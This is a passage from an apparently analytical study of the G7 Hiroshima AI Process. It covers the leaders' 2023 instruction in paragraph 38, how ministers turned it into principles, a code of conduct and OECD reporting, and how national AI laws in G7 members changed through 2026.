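The study describes the law as of 2024, and two of its examples were out of date when it appeared on 14 February 2025. Canada's AI bill had lapsed in January, when the government ended the parliamentary session, and President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

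| G7 member | Position in the study | Main change since |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | binding law before Parliament, plus a voluntary code | the bill died in January 2025 |
| EU, including France, Germany and Italy | AI Act published in July 2024 | amended in 2026, with later deadlines for high-risk systems |
| Japan | voluntary guidelines, and a party proposal for duties on developers of powerful models | a law to promote AI passed in May 2025, without penalties for companies |
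| United Kingdom | guidance for particular sectors, no general AI law | still no general AI law |
| United States | executive order, agency guidance and voluntary company commitments | order revoked in January 2025, still no general federal AI law |

These changes do not refute the finding that the documents cover similar subjects, since Canada's voluntary code survived the loss of the bill and Japan's guidelines survived the new law. But the changes removed some of the ways Habuka and Socol de la Osa hoped the Hiroshima code would enter national law. They had seen Canada's bill as a way to make the Hiroshima code's principles enforceable, and had expected the code to guide the stricter Japanese proposal.

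The legal divide has also widened. In 2023, Habuka grouped Canada with the EU as supporters of comprehensive, binding rules. By 2026, the EU was the only G7 participant with a comprehensive AI law that binds developers of high-risk systems across many sectors.

The EU's 2026 amendments do little to narrow this divide. They leave the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged for the eight categories of high-risk use, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). They do simplify obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

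Because the EU has delayed its high-risk rules, the developer of the hiring software can still base its work in all three markets on one voluntary risk assessment in December 2026, although it must also obey other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. From 2 December 2027, the developer will have to use the same assessment to help show that the software complies with EU law, and nothing in the G7 texts obliges the EU to accept it.

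## The instruction to set up the Hiroshima AI Process

Unlike the Action Plan, the Hiroshima AI Process had a deadline. In paragraph 38 the leaders told "relevant ministers" to establish it "through a G7 working group", "in an inclusive manner" and with the OECD and GPAI as partners, "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". The paragraph then lists five possible topics. A single meeting would have satisfied the letter of this instruction, but the ministers did far more.

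### The wording, clause by clause

The communiqué's phrase "relevant ministers" did not specify which ministers, and the work went to the digital and technology ministers. This suited most of the topics, but another minister is usually responsible for copyright. According to the G7 declaration from Takasaki, the three Japanese ministers who chaired that meeting were responsible for digital transformation, communications and industry. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, part of the education ministry, handles copyright policy in Japan.

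The leaders did not say whether the working group should be new, how often it should meet or whether it should publish anything. VnExpress' *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week* reports that within days of the summit, Japan's communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, announced a first meeting of officials for 30 May. The group met online, according to Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI*.

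The leaders had only encouraged the OECD to consider policy analysis and GPAI to run practical projects. The OECD took this as a firmer mandate than it was. It convened experts on 31 May, and its *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023) states that the G7 had "charged" the OECD with the work. The OECD also took stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI, which the leaders had called for without assigning it to anyone.

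By September the ministers had widened their discussion from generative AI to "advanced" AI systems, with a focus on foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. The wider term can also cover systems whose main danger is not the text or images they produce.

Much of the leaders' wording comes from the Takasaki declaration, in which the ministers "plan to convene" talks on the same five topics and see a need to take stock of generative AI "in the near term". The leaders changed that phrase to "immediately", a smaller increase in urgency than it seems, because Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says the ministers agreed at Takasaki to hold a forum on generative AI "as soon as possible".

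The leaders also dropped the ministers' aim to "continue promoting safety and trust" as generative AI develops. Where the ministers had listed disinformation, "including foreign information manipulation", the leaders listed foreign information manipulation, "including disinformation". The leaders' list therefore arguably leaves out domestic disinformation, such as a fake video that a political party makes of a rival in its own country.

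### Start or report by the end of the year?

The phrase "by the end of this year" comes at the end of a long clause, and it is unclear whether the ministers had to establish the process or hold the discussions by then. Some news outlets reported instead that the ministers had to present results by then.

Computing's *G7 leaders advocate for global AI standards* said the forum would "commence deliberations" by the end of the year. Ukrinform's *G7 calls to adopt international technical standards for artificial intelligence*, which relayed a Reuters report, said the leaders had agreed to establish it by then. But Gulf News and Swift, writing for Reuters, said the governments would present results by the end of the year. The accounts differ because Gulf News and Swift were reporting what the leaders had agreed the day before the communiqué came out.

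The Japanese government used both versions. In its summary of the leaders' lunch, the ministers are to report within the year, but in the Cabinet Office's provisional Japanese translation of paragraph 38, they are to create the process within the year.

The leaders most likely wanted both and put only the easier one in the communiqué. They could have asked for a report, as they did in paragraph 39, where they tell the ministers working on data flows to "report back to us". Matsumoto told reporters only that the forum hoped to have suggestions for the leaders by the later deadline, the end of the year.

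If the date was for starting, the ministers met it seven months early. In practice they treated it as a deadline for finishing. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) calls the September results "mid-term", which implies that final ones were due. In a leaders' statement of 30 October, the G7 (2023) settled the question by ordering a "Comprehensive Policy Framework" and a work plan, both by the end of the year. In another leaders' statement, of 6 December, the G7 (2023) endorsed both.

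Compliance scores are of limited use for judging an instruction like this one. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades each member on selected promises from every summit, which works best for promises a government can keep or break on its own. The ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process together, so grading members on setting it up would hardly distinguish between them.

### Five optional topics

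The leaders said the discussions "could include topics such as" governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign information manipulation and responsible use, so the ministers were free to leave out any of these topics or add others.

Their starting point was a stocktaking report, the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which presents the results of a questionnaire to G7 members. In their statement of 7 September, the G7 ministers said the members' main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety. The members saw opportunities to raise productivity, promote innovation, improve healthcare and help address the climate crisis.

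Three of the leaders' five topics are among these concerns, but the overlap is weak evidence that the leaders had chosen well. The ministers described the report as based on priorities from the communiqué, and the same governments that had agreed the communiqué answered the questionnaire. The OECD calls the results "a snapshot in time", and they show what those governments worried about in the first half of 2023, not how much harm generative AI was causing.

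The ministers' hour-long video conference on 7 September produced ten draft principles for developers. By 30 October there were eleven principles and a code of conduct, and the leaders welcomed both. On 1 December the G7 ministers added principles for everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. They combined all these texts with the OECD report and a set of joint projects into the policy framework.

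| Topic in paragraph 38 | Position on 7 September 2023 | Position in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | ten draft principles for developers | eleven principles and a code for developers, twelve principles for all |
| Intellectual property | left for further consideration | part of one principle, shared with personal data |
| Transparency | draft principles on public reporting and watermarks | both kept, with more qualifications |
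| Foreign information manipulation, including disinformation | research projects planned | a competition for ideas, and further projects |
| Responsible use | principles promised | a twelfth principle, mainly on skills and awareness |

The ministers did more on governance than on any other topic. Under the principles, developers should look for risks before and after they release a system, publish their policies for managing those risks, and protect their systems against intruders and disloyal staff. Nearly all of this is work for companies. The governments wrote only that the principles "can inform" their own policymaking, so a G7 member could support the whole framework without changing any of its own rules.

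The work on governance also brought back the term "risk-based", which the leaders had left out in May. The fifth principle, which the leaders welcomed in October, calls for risk management policies "grounded in a risk-based approach". At about the same time, CERRE (2023), a Brussels think tank, recommended the EU's risk-based approach to the G7. But the principle is much looser than the EU's system because it lets developers decide which risks deserve the most attention.

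Intellectual property received the least attention. The OECD's questionnaire had identified it as a key concern, yet none of the ten draft principles from September covered it, and the ministers said only that they would "continue to consider" copyright. The eleventh principle, added by 30 October, calls for "appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property". Under the code, developers should comply with applicable law and are encouraged to respect copyrighted content.

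The G7 did not say whether developers need permission to train models on copyrighted works, whether they must pay, or who owns what the models produce. "Appropriate" was probably the most that the members could agree on, and one likely reason is that their laws differ. Japan broadly permits the use of copyrighted works for training, the EU lets copyright holders opt out of much of it, and in the United States its legality depends on whether a court finds the use fair. Copyright was also outside the remit of many of the ministers in the room, which probably made agreement harder.

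The ministers were more concrete on transparency. They asked developers to report publicly what their systems can do, where they fail, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate. Anyone can check whether a company has published such a report, but it is harder to check whether the report is complete. The ministers also asked developers to help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks. The September draft asked for this without conditions, but the final version adds "where technically feasible". That condition is sensible given the state of the technology, but it also gives an excuse to companies that don't want to label their content.

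The results on disinformation were mostly plans. The main project was the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, in which the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO and other partners wanted to find and test ideas for countering disinformation. In December the ministers were still promising to "explore measures and practices". The watermarking principle helps to some extent, but it does not stop a foreign government from using a model without watermarks. The leaders' idea of practical projects suited this topic best, but seven months was too short for projects to produce much.

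The G7 addressed responsible use last, in the December principles for all "AI actors". In the twelfth principle, the G7 asks these actors to improve digital literacy, training and awareness, and encourages them to share information about new risks. The other eleven principles apply to them only "when and as relevant and appropriate". An employer whose recruiters use a chatbot to summarise job applications could infer from the principles that it should train the recruiters, but not which applications they should read themselves.

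The ministers also used their freedom to add topics. The principles cover cybersecurity, insider threats, incident reporting and safety research, none of which is on the leaders' list. Because the leaders' wording was optional, the ministers could address some of the dangers missing from paragraph 38 without asking for a new mandate, just as they could say little about copyright.

### How inclusive the process was

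The leaders did not define "in an inclusive manner", which could mean involving other governments, or companies, researchers and civil society. Kyoko Yoshinaga of Georgetown University told Gulf News during the summit that as many countries as possible should join the discussion, including lower-income ones.

The ministers' meetings on the process did not meet that standard. Only the G7 members, the EU, the OECD and GPAI took part on 7 September, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, whereas the Takasaki meeting had also included guest countries. Other countries could take part at most indirectly, through their membership of the OECD and GPAI.

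Consultation with people outside government was broader but hurried. In September the ministers still planned to ask academics, civil society and industry for their views, and less than eight weeks later the leaders welcomed the principles and the code. In the same statement, the leaders told ministers to consult widely, "including developing and emerging economies", although the texts for developers were already finished. In December the ministers thanked "numerous stakeholders around the globe" for taking part in consultations, but did not say which comments had led to changes.

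Other governments got a formal role in May 2024, when Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting in Paris. It began with 49 countries and regions, mostly OECD members and including the G7 itself. Its members were supporting texts that the G7 had already written, but they may have more influence on future versions, because the ministers call the principles and the code "living" documents and have promised to keep them under review.

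### What became of the process after 2023

GPAI, one of the two partners that the leaders named, no longer works separately. In a merger announced in 2024, GPAI and the OECD countries' work on AI "joined forces under the GPAI brand", according to the OECD's *Generative AI* page. The division of labour in paragraph 38, with analysis at one organisation and projects at the other, has therefore lost most of its meaning.

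The most durable result is company reporting, which the leaders had not mentioned in May 2023. The ministers' work plan of December 2023 included a public list of organisations that commit to the code and a proposal for monitoring whether they apply it. The list alone would have been weak evidence that they do, because a company can sign up without changing its practices. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 therefore asked the OECD to develop a way of monitoring how organisations apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the reporting framework opened in February 2025, after a pilot.

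Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu were among the organisations that reported. The OECD analysed the reports in September 2025 and found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The reports are useful evidence of what careful companies do, or at least what they are willing to say they do, but they are poor evidence about the industry as a whole because reporting is voluntary and a company with something to hide can choose not to report.

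The G7 has since moved on to other questions. At Kananaskis in 2025, the leaders concentrated on AI adoption. At Evian in June 2026, they promised closer ties on AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). In September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

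The digital ministers took up a related idea at an online meeting on 20 October 2026. They discussed AI security and the protection of young people online, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The protection of young people continues a concern from paragraph 38, where the leaders wrote about children's safety on internet platforms. AI security, which covers the safety of the most advanced models, is close to what the leaders had left out. The meeting led to a chair's statement on AI security, a form that governments often use when they have not negotiated a joint text. The statement raises a high-level group of experts as one option.
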